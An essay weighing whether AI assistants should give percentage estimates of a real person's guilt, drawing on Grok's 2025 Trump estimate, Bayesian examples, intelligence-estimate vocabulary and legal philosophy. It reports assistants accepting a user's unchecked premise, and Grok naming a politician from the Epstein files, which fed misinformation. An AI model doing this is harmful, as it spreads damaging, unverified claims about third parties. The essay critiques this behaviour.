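# Should AI Assistants Estimate the Probability That a Real Person Is Guilty?

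## What is being asked, and how a probability of guilt is built

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok how likely it is that a named person committed a crime. Often no court has ruled on the matter, and the public evidence is mostly circumstantial association, meaning a link to a crime or criminal that does not itself show the person took part. For example, the person may have known the criminal, been nearby, or been named in a record. Some assistants reply with a percentage, while others decline or describe the evidence without giving a figure. People disagree about which reply is right, and legal scholars have argued since the early 1970s about the related question of whether courts should reason about guilt in numbers at all.

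### Grok's answer of March 2025

One such exchange drew wide press coverage. In March 2025, EJ Montini, a columnist at the *Arizona Republic*, wrote about an answer that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had given about President Donald Trump. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'* reprinted the prompt, in which a user asked for "the likelihood from 1-100 that Trump is a Putin-compromised asset". The user told Grok to draw on all public information since 1980 and on Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin", and contrasted that failure with his readiness to attack allies. Grok put the likelihood at 75–85%, "leaning toward the higher end". Montini wondered whether such technology was a help or a hindrance.

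Crooks and Liars' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025), a partisan blog post, quotes Grok's grounds at length. According to Grok's answer, Trump came to rely on money from sources tied to Russia and other former Soviet states as he went through bankruptcies in the 1990s and 2000s, and two of his sons made remarks about Russian money in 2008 and 2014. The answer also cites Trump's unwillingness to criticize Putin and leaked Kremlin documents, reported by the *Guardian* in 2021, which suggested that Putin had approved an operation to back Trump in 2016. According to the answer, the estimate allowed for other explanations, such as naivety or a shared ideology. The passage quoted in Al-Sibai's *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset* acknowledges that no "smoking gun" proved direct control and describes the material as partly "circumstantial evidence".

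Accounts differ on who first asked Grok the question. Al-Sibai reports that Montini did, while Sea and Job, a weaker source, credits a nearly identical prompt to Ed Krassenstein, a user of the social network X. In that version, Grok gave a range of 75% to 90% and called it "a probabilistic judgment, not a verdict". Newsweek then asked Grok the same question several times in one day and got similar answers, though the upper figure once rose to 90%.

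Other assistants' answers varied much more widely. When TechIssuesToday tried the prompt on five of them, ChatGPT answered 60–85% and DeepSeek 40%. Gemini declined, citing limits on what it could discuss about politics and elections. Claude also gave no figure, saying the matter was too speculative without classified information and that the Mueller investigation had made no finding of criminal conspiracy. Meta AI at first repeated press coverage of Grok's answer, and gave its own estimate of 80–85% only when the tester asked for an independent analysis. This was one person's informal trial, so the exact figures carry little weight. But Meta AI's first reply shows one way agreement among assistants can mislead, because it drew on news reports of another chatbot's estimate.

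The wording of the prompt matters too. The questioner demanded a number and stated as fact that Trump had never said anything negative about Putin, which a careful analyst would have checked first. An assistant that accepts such a premise without checking it lets the questioner supply part of the evidence.

### What the number is a probability of

"Compromised asset" can mean anything from a recruited agent who takes orders to someone who is useful to a foreign government without knowing it, and it is not the name of a crime. Grok's answer leaned toward the second meaning, describing a "useful idiot" whose ego and debts made him "unwittingly pliable". The press was less careful. Newsweek paraphrased the same 75–85% as the chance that Trump was a Russian spy, and Raw Story as the chance that he "more or less works for Putin".

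Those claims would all have the same probability only by coincidence. Everyone who knowingly spies for a government is under its influence, but many people could be under its influence without spying, so spying can never be more probable than influence and will usually be less probable. A reader who applies the same percentage to a stronger claim makes an arithmetic error, whether or not the person is guilty.

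The probability that someone was "involved" in a crime depends on what "involved" means. Suppose a court has convicted a man named Paul Orrin of billing a hospital for work that nobody did, and his address book contains the phone number of Nora Vell, a bookkeeper. Somebody asks an assistant how likely it is that Vell was "involved". If the word means that she knew Orrin, the answer is close to 100%. If it means that she took money without knowing where it came from, the answer is lower, and if it means that she committed fraud, the answer may be as low as 2%.

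Forensic scientists and legal theorists separate such claims into levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to apply probability theory to trials, distinguishes three. A source-level hypothesis concerns where a trace came from, for example that the number in the address book is Vell's. An activity-level hypothesis concerns what somebody did, for example that Vell prepared the false invoices. An offense-level hypothesis is the claim of guilt itself, which for fraud normally requires that she knew the invoices were false. Few kinds of evidence bear directly on the offense. Even a DNA match, with odds of a chance coincidence of one in many millions, is direct evidence only of where the material came from, and the person it came from may have left it there innocently. Names in records are usually even less direct evidence of the offense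 than DNA is.

That gap explains the trouble with a common kind of request, in which a user asks about a document and other people read the reply as an accusation. Firstpost's *How AI Turned the Epstein Files Into a Viral Misinformation Trap* describes users on X asking Grok whether Indian names appeared in the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. Grok said yes and named a prominent politician mentioned in a 2019 email. Firstpost calls the claims that then circulated about him unverified and taken out of context. Whether a name appears in a file can be checked, but its appearance doesn't establish what the person did.

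Requests also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. "Did Vell take part in the fraud?" is about something that either happened or did not. Its probability can still fall between 0 and 1 because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most legal probabilists treat it as a degree of belief, which ought to reflect the available evidence. "Will Vell commit fraud in the next two years?" is about the future. To answer it, a forecaster can use an actuarial risk tool, a formula that scores a person's chance of a future event from how often it happened to similar people. The forecaster can later look up what happened, or at least whether the police made an arrest. Many questions about past guilt are never resolved in this way.

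The mathematics is the same whoever is asked about, but the information that goes into it differs, and so does the damage if the result is wrong. A president has a vast public record, much of it written by opponents and supporters, and can reply to an accusation before the whole country. Vell's record may contain only a phone number, a job and a photograph from a dinner. She may share her name with somebody else, and the person asking may be her landlord or her employer.

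### From a prior to a posterior

Once the claim is fixed, for example as "Vell knowingly helped to prepare the false invoices", probability theory gives a way to estimate how likely it is. The estimate starts from a base rate, the share of a group (the reference class) that has the property in question. Here the reference class might be the business contacts of people convicted of invoice fraud, and this example assumes that 1% of them knowingly helped. (The figure is invented, as is everything else about Vell.) Other groups could be used just as well and would give different rates, a problem with its own literature. If we take 1% as the probability that Vell helped before we consider any further evidence, it is called the prior probability.

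Now a piece of evidence arrives: Vell had dinner with Orrin in the week of the first false invoice. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if the person is innocent. Suppose that half of all guilty contacts would have dined with the organizer that week, and 5% of innocent ones. The ratio is 50 divided by 5, or 10. The posterior probability, the probability after taking the dinner into account, follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

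posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%.

Counting people gives the same result. Among 10,000 such contacts, 100 are guilty and 9,900 are innocent. The dinner took place for 50 of the guilty and 495 of the innocent, so 545 people fit the evidence, and 50 of them, about 9%, are guilty.

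Vell has a 91% chance of being innocent in this example, but many people would have guessed far lower because of a well-known mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. They would treat the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence, and conclude that Vell has only a 5% chance of being innocent because only 5% of innocent contacts had such a dinner. The opposite error, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the defense attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss the dinner as worthless because most people who fit it are innocent. The dinner is fairly strong evidence, since it multiplied the odds of Vell's guilt by ten, even though guilt remains improbable.

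The prior matters less when the evidence is strong. With the same dinner, a prior of 0.1% gives a posterior of about 1%, a prior of 10% gives 53%, and a prior of 30% gives 81%, so an analyst can defend one of these answers only by defending the prior behind it. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a prior of 1% leads to 91% and a prior of 10% to 99%, so two people who disagree about the starting point end up fairly close together. Repeating the calculation over a range of priors is called a sensitivity analysis. Social ties and shared locations seldom come with measured likelihood ratios, let alone ratios in the thousands, and raising the probability of Vell's guilt from 1% to 80% on one piece of evidence would take a ratio of nearly 400.

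An accuser will rarely stop at one piece of evidence. Suppose Vell also appears in a photograph with Orrin and once belonged to the same sailing club, and each of these facts alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying all three ratios turns the 1% prior into a posterior of 91%. But this is valid only if the three facts are independent, both among guilty people and among innocent ones. If Vell was at the dinner because it was the sailing club's dinner, and somebody took the photograph there, then the three are nearly one fact, and the posterior should stay close to 9%. Long lists of associations are especially prone to this error, because friendships and workplaces produce many records of the same connection.

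In the 1960s, a California jury convicted Malcolm and Janet Collins of robbery after the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply assumed frequencies for six features of the robbers, including a beard, a mustache, a blond woman and a yellow convertible. The result was a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would have all six. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The features were not independent, since bearded men often have mustaches, and nobody had obtained the individual frequencies by a reliable method. Even a correct figure would have been the probability that an innocent couple would match the description, which jurors could easily have mistaken for the probability that the Collinses were innocent.

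The likelihood ratio also depends on which innocent explanation is being considered. The encyclopedia discusses a puzzle in which witnesses saw a murder suspect driving into a small town shortly before the killing. The prosecution says he came to commit the murder, and the defense says he came to visit his mother. The drive is equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the sighting doesn't change their relative odds. If the alternative is instead that he was never in town, the sighting matters a great deal. Similarly, Vell's dinner looks suspicious when she is compared with Orrin's average contact, but hardly suspicious if she is his cousin.

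In the extracts from its answer that Raw Story and Crooks and Liars published, Grok named no reference class or prior, and did not estimate how much more often the facts it listed would turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. It wrote that the evidence would "tilt the scale" and then gave a percentage range. A percentage reached this way has the form of a posterior, but a reader who doubts it cannot find which step they disagree with.

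It might still be a good percentage, just as an experienced doctor's hunch may be good without a calculation. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the claims to which an assistant gives 70%, about 70% should prove true. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If Vell later confesses, that does not make the 9% a mistake, since about nine in every hundred people with similar evidence against them are guilty. There is some reason to doubt that assistants are well calibrated on guilt, because *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that earlier AI systems for predicting verdicts lean substantially toward "guilty". Replacing the figure with a word would not avoid the problem, because researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that chatbots and people often use words such as "probably"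 for different percentages.

### Three positions

There are three main views in the debate about what an assistant should do. The first is that it should give a probability of guilt, with its reasons and uncertainty, as a forecaster would. The second is that it should never give a number for a real person's guilt, however the user words the request. The third, which falls between these, is that it should report only how strong the evidence is. This means describing the likelihood ratio and leaving the prior, and therefore the posterior, to someone else.

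People who hold these views can agree on all the arithmetic above. They disagree first about whether there is a right prior for someone like Vell, who is at once a contact of a fraudster, a bookkeeper in her city and a person with no criminal record. They also disagree about whether an assistant's estimates would be accurate, and how anyone could find out when so many accusations never reach a verdict. Courts and police forces have long scored people with actuarial tools, and each side interprets that experience differently. Another question is how to weigh the harm a wrong 80% does to an innocent person against the usefulness of a right one, since a journalist deciding whom to investigate and an employer deciding whom to dismiss need different things from a probability. And some of the choice may not be the assistant's to make, because defamation and privacy law, and AI companies' rules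 for their own products, already restrict what it may say about a living person.

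## The case for giving a number

People who want assistants to state a probability of guilt point out that assistants often hint at one instead. An assistant that avoids percentages may write that Nora Vell's involvement in the hospital fraud is "possible", or that her dinner with Orrin "raises serious questions". Anyone who reads that comes away with some idea of how likely she is to have helped him. Supporters argue that the assistant has therefore given an estimate, but in words that readers interpret differently and nobody can check afterwards.

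### What people take "serious possibility" to mean

The classic evidence comes from intelligence work. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had read the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

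The confusion among the authors troubled Kent more than the confusion among their readers. He and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but settled on five after seeing that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions.

| Phrase | Probability in Kent's chart |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
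| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The chart never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom he called the "poets", thought that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. People and chatbots may understand even "probable" differently, since Fortune reported a finding that they often attach different percentages to such words.

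The phrases that AI companies recommend have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" together as ways to offer a leading guess that has a decent chance of being wrong. In Kent's scheme, "we believe" means about 75%, while "might" has no odds attached. A landlord who reads "I believe Vell was involved" and an employer who reads "Vell might have been involved" could act very differently, even though the assistant's estimate was the same in both cases.

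Kent thought that some questions had no odds. He reserved the word "possible", without a modifier, for important matters that an analyst could describe only as neither certain nor impossible. He was comfortable with circumstantial evidence when there was enough of it. For example, if all the aircraft parked at a new airfield are military, and the support buildings look like those at known bases, an analyst can be about 90% sure that the airfield is military. Analysts had seen many airfields whose purpose they knew, but very few people have seen many bookkeepers who dined with fraudsters and later learned which of them were guilty. Kent's views therefore support only part of what his modern admirers want.

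He also said that policymakers would not accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer and threatened to ask somebody who knew less. Users of AI assistants can do the same in seconds. In the informal trial of the Trump prompt described earlier, two assistants withheld a figure and three others gave one. Supporters of numbers infer that when the most careful assistant refuses, the user merely goes to a careless one. That is true of some users, but a wrong figure may also do more damage when it comes from a source known for being careful.

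### Keeping score

People can score a numerical forecast once they know the truth. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim proved true, 0 if false), so lower is better. If an assistant put the probability of Vell's guilt at 9%, its score would be 0.09², or about 0.008, if she proved to be innocent, and 0.91², or about 0.83, if she proved to be guilty.

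This method also rewards candor. Suppose the assistant's real estimate is *q* and it reports *p*. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on what the assistant reports, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. An assistant whose estimate was 9% would therefore score worse on average if it reported 30% to seem tough on fraud, or 1% to be kind, than if it reported 9%.

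The phrase "serious questions" can't be proved wrong, because it is compatible with any verdict. In a section on such language headed "The Lurking Weasel", Kent wrote that writers facing a difficult estimate look for an expression that conveys a definite meaning but absolves them of responsibility for it. He was most critical of "reportedly", because a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the report is almost certainly true or almost certainly nonsense. He advised writers to make the judgment unmistakable and "unmistakably ours".

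People can also correct a number before any verdict arrives. Suppose an assistant reports 91% for Vell because it has counted the dinner, the photograph and the sailing club as independent facts. If it shows this working, a friend of hers can point out that all three come from one club dinner, and the figure falls to about 9%. If the assistant had written of "a troubling pattern of contacts" instead, the friend would have had no specific step to dispute. The assistant does need to show its working, because a bare 91% would be almost as hard to dispute as the vague phrase.

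Legal probabilists have long asked courts to reason in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their critics describe cases in which a high probability of guilt still does not seem to justify a verdict. An assistant does not pass sentence, so its defenders think the objection does not apply to it. But most suspicions never reach a verdict, so there is often no outcome to score the number against.

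### The LessWrong survey on the Knox case

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and probability, once estimated the probability of guilt in a real case. Meredith Kercher, a British student, was murdered in Perugia, Italy, in November 2007. An Italian court convicted Rudy Guede of the killing, and in December 2009 another court convicted Kercher's American roommate, Amanda Knox, and Knox's boyfriend, Raffaele Sollecito. Within days, a forum member using the name komponisto asked others to estimate the probability that each of the three was guilty.

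In *You Be the Jury* (2009), komponisto asked readers new to the case to browse two websites, one fiercely in favor of the verdict and one fiercely against it. He avoided neutral summaries because he wanted to see how people responded to committed advocates, as jurors must. He asked readers who already knew the case to give their estimates first, then do the reading if they could and report any change. Everyone was to answer before looking at other people's comments, and to guess how closely they would agree with his own opinion, which he withheld.

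He did not fully conceal his view. He wrote that it was strong, and one reader explained that a strong view in favor of innocence was much easier to imagine. The participants were also volunteers from a single forum, and nobody could ensure that they read both sites.

komponisto's follow-up, *The Amanda Knox Test* (2009), reported an average probability of guilt of 35% for Knox. gwern's *Amanda Knox: post mortem* (2011) gathered the estimates from the comments on both posts, including some from people who had already seen komponisto's argument. These average about 27% for Knox, 26% for Sollecito and 87% for Guede. The estimates for Knox range from 0 to 99%, and more than half are 20% or lower.

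In *The Amanda Knox Test*, komponisto argued that even 35% was much too high. He wrote that an investigator should begin at the body and work outward, because traces close to the crime are the most informative. Investigators found Guede's DNA in Kercher's room and inside her body. Komponisto dismissed two disputed DNA samples, from a bra clasp and a knife, and held that there was no comparable trace of Knox or Sollecito. He called it "privileging the hypothesis" to start with a person who seems suspicious and then look for a story in which she did it, because this gave an idea attention that no evidence justified.

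Komponisto compared the two kinds of evidence in bits, where one bit halves the number of suspects. Reading a person's behavior might at best pick one culprit out of a hundred, which takes 6 or 7 bits. DNA can in principle pick one person out of the whole human race, which takes more than 30. Knox had hung up after three seconds when she telephoned Kercher. Komponisto allowed that an innocent person might rarely do that, but he thought it would be far stranger for her to have joined in a violent killing and left no trace in the room.

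His reasoning follows Bayes' rule. He starts with a very low prior, treats the evidence for guilt as weak, and counts the absence of traces against guilt. The argument is weakest where it moves from one man's DNA to another person's innocence. DNA shows only who left it, so komponisto had to add that a killing by several people was improbable to begin with and that nothing linked Guede to the other two. One reader, who thought Knox guilty, argued at length in *Debunking komponisto on Amanda Knox (long)* that the post was misleading.

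Komponisto's figures drew as much criticism as his reasoning, and a vague answer would not have started that argument. He first put Knox's probability of guilt at about 0.1%. After readers objected that hardly anything learned from the internet could justify such confidence, he changed it to 1%, "or 0.1 at most", and admitted that he had not allowed for his own overconfidence. In 2011 he decided that this change had been a mistake too, because he knew the case better than most readers and had reason to be more confident than they were.

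But people still misunderstood each other when they gave numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had written that anyone who gave more than 15% was paying too much attention to bad evidence. The list in gwern's post gave 15% as Yudkowsky's own estimate, and Yudkowsky protested that he had meant something far lower. Another participant said his 5% and 95% just stood for "pretty damned unlikely" and "pretty damn sure", so they were no more exact than those words. A reader who gave 20% set a better example by explaining that when similar stories had persuaded him someone was wrongly convicted, he had later changed his mind about one time in five. Others could then question whether his memory was accurate or whether those cases were really similar.

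### What the courts decided, and what one case can prove

Knox spent four years in prison before an appeal court acquitted and released her in 2011. As Duncan (2017) recounts in *What Not To Do When Your Roommate Is Murdered In Italy*, an Italian court then retried her in her absence and convicted her again, and in 2015 Italy's supreme court exonerated both her and Sollecito.

Most of the LessWrong participants had therefore leaned the right way, against the verdict of a court that had heard the case for a year. But one case cannot show that careful amateurs with a few websites estimate guilt well, because calibration can only be measured over many answers. Someone who gave Knox a 1% chance of guilt had assigned 99% to her innocence, which is only about one and a half times the 65% assigned by someone who put her guilt at 35%. Her innocence therefore hardly distinguishes between those two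 forecasters, and it counts heavily only against people who were nearly certain she was guilty. It would take hundreds of 1% claims from the same person to learn whether they come true about one time in a hundred.

The estimates for Sollecito and Guede concern the same case as the estimate for Knox, so they don't count as two more independent tests. Most participants gave Knox and Sollecito the same figure or nearly the same, because the accusations against them were either both true or both false. And komponisto had picked the case because it was controversial and he already held a strong opinion about it. A fair test would draw cases at random, including dull ones in which the first verdict was correct.

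The verdicts used to score the estimates also changed. An unchanged estimate of 35%, scored against the latest verdict, would have had a Brier penalty of 0.42 after the first conviction in December 2009, 0.12 after the acquittal, 0.42 again after the second conviction, and 0.12 after the exoneration. One participant, who had put the probability of Knox's guilt at 50% and by 2011 had little doubt of her innocence, said that people would never know for sure, and that such exercises were partly meant to help people learn to live with that.

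### When a low number helps the accused

The Knox case also illustrates the most humane argument for giving a number, that it can help clear someone. Komponisto guessed that about 60% of the Italian public thought her guilty when he wrote. Someone who had absorbed the press coverage and then saw an estimate of a few percent, with the reasons for it, would have had to move a long way toward believing her innocent.

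Vell might benefit in the same way. Suppose her neighbors have heard about the address book and the dinner, and think she is probably guilty. An assistant could explain that about ten of every eleven contacts who fit that evidence are innocent, so the probability that she is guilty is only about 9%. The counting would also show the neighbors where they went wrong. Refusing to answer would leave the rumor uncorrected, and saying "there are serious questions" would reinforce it.

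An assistant could not keep this benefit by giving only low estimates and declining to give high ones. Once users noticed the pattern, they would take each refusal to mean that the number was high. To clear Vell with 9%, the assistant must also be willing to tell users that someone else is 80% likely to be guilty, and some of the people given that estimate will be innocent.

A 9% chance of guilt also doesn't sound like an acquittal to everyone. Neighbors who were nearly sure Vell was guilty will think better of her, but her employer, who had never wondered about it, will learn that his bookkeeper has about a one in eleven chance of being a fraudster. In Kent's vocabulary, the same 9% is "almost certainly not", which sounds much kinder. Kent himself noticed that calling something with a 30% chance "improbable" may make it seem less likely than the analyst intends. The forum's 35% estimate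 for Knox pleased komponisto because he took it as a sign that its members would have acquitted her, but he also asked his readers how they would like to hear that there was a 35% chance they were murderers.

The figure can also get separated from the reasons for it. Kent's office once had to produce tables about weapons on almost no evidence, and it overprinted them in red with a warning that nobody should use them without the cautionary text. A screenshot of an assistant's answer has no such protection. Supporters can reply that people also crop answers given in words, and that "9%" at least keeps its meaning when cropped. This is a fair reply for low numbers, but it also makes the danger of high ones clearer, since they too keep their meaning without the reasons.

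### Honesty, and the right to decline

AI companies' own guidance gives these arguments some support. In October 2025, OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer explicitly asked for them, as a user does by demanding a likelihood from 1 to 100. OpenAI also ranked a right answer, even a hedged one, above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, even if hedged. That ranking suits questions such as the population of Paraguay but fits a probability of guilt badly, because a single estimate, such as 9% for Vell, is neither right nor wrong on its own.

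In the same guidance, OpenAI asked models to consider how a wrong answer could harm the user, but in Vell's case it would harm someone else. OpenAI did mention such people in its general discussion of risks, where it listed inaccurate and damaging claims about a person, amplified by social media, among the errors to prevent, and expressing uncertainty among the remedies. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them requires models to be truthful about their uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

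*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's principles for its assistant, Claude, offers a more direct moral argument. It asks for calibrated uncertainty, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than one has, and condemns "epistemic cowardice", the habit of giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. It also rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and denies that being unhelpful is ever automatically safe. An assistant fails by this standard if its estimate for Vell is 9% but it writes of "serious questions" because a figure might cause trouble. It could have foreseen that many readers would take the phrase to mean something far above 9%.

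Yet Askell and colleagues also say Claude can decline to share an opinion and still be honest. A plain refusal doesn't mislead the user about Vell, because the user knows Claude gave no estimate. The charge of cowardice therefore applies to the hint, not to an open refusal. To show that a number is better than a refusal, its supporters need to appeal to helpfulness, but the constitution also asks Claude to weigh the interests of people other than its users. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, but they accept that rules make sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to matter. Opponents of giving a number believe this is true of accusations of crime.

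Calibration can be a reason not to give a single figure. The 9% for Vell becomes 53% if the prior is 10% instead of 1%. An assistant with no good reason to choose between those priors would claim more than it knew if it reported only 9%. It could report both results and explain that they differ because of the prior, which a supporter of numbers would consider the honest answer. A user deciding whether to trust Vell would then know that the probability of guilt ranges from unlikely to about even.

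## The case for withholding the number

Many philosophers think that even an accurate and openly reasoned probability of guilt can be a bad reason to treat somebody as guilty. They worry most about bare statistical evidence, which gives the proportion of guilty people in a group but nothing specific to the individual. Most of them have written about courts, and they use invented cases with exact odds so that nobody can blame the discomfort on poor data.

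### Gatecrashers, prisoners and a blue bus

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence, so the probability that A didn't pay is 50.1%. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false, so the organizers should apparently win the price of admission from A. Cohen thought this "manifestly unjust", in a passage reprinted in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021). The organizers could use the same evidence to win against every other spectator, including the 499 who would then have to pay twice.

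The criminal version goes back to the legal scholar Charles Nesson in 1979. In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, but nobody can tell which one he is. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people who have considered the case would not convict him.

A third case comes from Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*. A blue bus negligently runs somebody down, and the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. The probability that the bus was the defendant's is therefore 80%, far more than a civil claim requires. Tribe had in mind a real lawsuit over a 1941 accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts, where a bus forced a driver into a parked car and did not stop. Only one company ran a line on that street, but the state's highest court refused to hold it liable. According to the philosopher Martin Smith's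 *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor the driver's claim but ruled that this was not enough.

The size of the risk can't explain these reactions. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits against the Blue Bus Company. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court that relied on either kind of evidence would be wrong equally often, but courts normally accept the witness and reject the market share.

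Schauer thinks two of the three puzzles come from a misunderstanding of how courts work. A court tries somebody for a particular act. There were 501 fraudulent entries at the rodeo, and the probability that A made any given one is only 1 in 1,000. If a prosecutor charges a prisoner with inflicting the only knife wound, the probability that he did so is 1 in 100. The objection doesn't apply to the Blue Bus case, which involved only one accident. It is less convincing for the prisoners, since a legislature could make joining such an attack a crime in itself, and the probability would then be 99% again.

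His point matters more for assistants, because their users often ask whether someone was "involved" without specifying the act. Schauer imagines a man facing four independent accusations, each 80% likely to be true. None reaches the 90% or more that a criminal conviction might need, but the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. An assistant asked whether this man is an offender could answer with near certainty without being able to name anything he did. Schauer wonders, though, whether the law is right to refuse to convict in such a case.

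### What the statistics might lack

*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) argues that purely statistical evidence lacks a causal link to the particular defendant's guilt. In its example, a recklessly driven cab causes an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten cabs. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way to her. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. The company's share of the town's cabs has no such connection with the accident, so a jury that relied on it and reached the right verdict would merely have been lucky.

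Thomson's test doesn't separate numbers from other evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial makeup from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant, so those statistics pass. Vell's dinner with Orrin also passes, because a plan to commit fraud together would explain why they met. The 1% base rate for contacts of fraudsters fails. Circumstantial association therefore often combines a group statistic, which sets the prior, with something the person did, which determines the likelihood ratio.

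One of Thomson's own examples is a problem for her view that probability alone cannot make evidence individualized. A witness sees a killer with four unusual features, a combination that one man in ten million shares. If there are a billion men, 100 of them fit the description, and a defendant who fits it is only 1% likely to be the killer. Thomson then adds a fifth feature, a single eye in the middle of the forehead, which makes the combination so rare that the defendant is almost certainly the only man who has it. She accepts that the evidence is now individualized. But the fifth feature only made the description rarer, and rarity is a matter of probability.

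Enoch and colleagues propose a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose a woman has a one-in-a-million lottery ticket and hasn't heard the result. She can't know that she lost, because she would believe the same thing if she had won. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, because the newspaper would most probably have printed her number if she had won. This is true even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million. The eyewitness is like the newspaper, while market share is like the lottery odds, since it would be the same whichever company's bus caused the accident.

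Thomson mentions a case that fits this test badly. Someone puts cold chicken in the icebox in the morning and believes in the afternoon that it is still there. She would believe this even if burglars had eaten it at noon, but in ordinary circumstances most of us would say that she knows it is there. Enoch and colleagues know that philosophers have found many counterexamples to sensitivity, and they assume only that something close to it matters.

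They also deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. Parents choosing a justice system for their children to live under would pick one that made fewer mistakes over one that insisted on philosophically respectable evidence. Enoch and colleagues therefore base their legal argument on incentives. If a spectator can lose the rodeo's lawsuit just for being in the seats, a spectator who expects to be sued has no reason to pay at the gate. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) repeated their doubt that theories of knowledge should decide legal policy.

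Ross, in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, doubts that such cases are common enough to change how a bus company trains its drivers. He also tests the theories by combining several statistics. Suppose the Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on a route and the Red Company 25%. The bus that harmed the victim left tire marks that fit 90% of Blue's buses and 5% of Red's, and a hubcap that fits 96% of Blue's and 2% of Red's. If tires and hubcaps are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was Blue's are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. All of this evidence is statistical, yet it seems wrong to leave the victim without compensation.

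Ross argues that a finding against Blue would still be insensitive, because the evidence would have been the same if a Red bus had caused the accident. This seems mistaken, since only 5% of Red's buses have those tires and a Red bus would most probably have left different marks. His example is a stronger objection to the simpler idea that statistics can never be enough to hold somebody responsible.

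Smith's argument depends on whether an error would need explaining. He imagines that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and that only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe with a television, and the only evidence against him is that 99 of the 100 are thieves. If Joe is the one who paid, that needs no special explanation, since someone had to be. But if a witness swears that she saw Joe steal a television and he did not, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or that somebody framed him. Smith says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" when the claim could be false only if something had happened that calls for a special explanation. A witness can provide such support even if she is wrong more often than an inference from the statistic would be.

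According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a belief about probability, such as "it is more than 50% likely that he is liable", can be knowledge or fall short of it, just as a full belief can. A civil court would need to know that the defendant is probably liable, and a criminal court would need to know at least that he is extremely likely to be guilty. If bare statistics don't provide such knowledge, a court can't rely on them, however high the figure.

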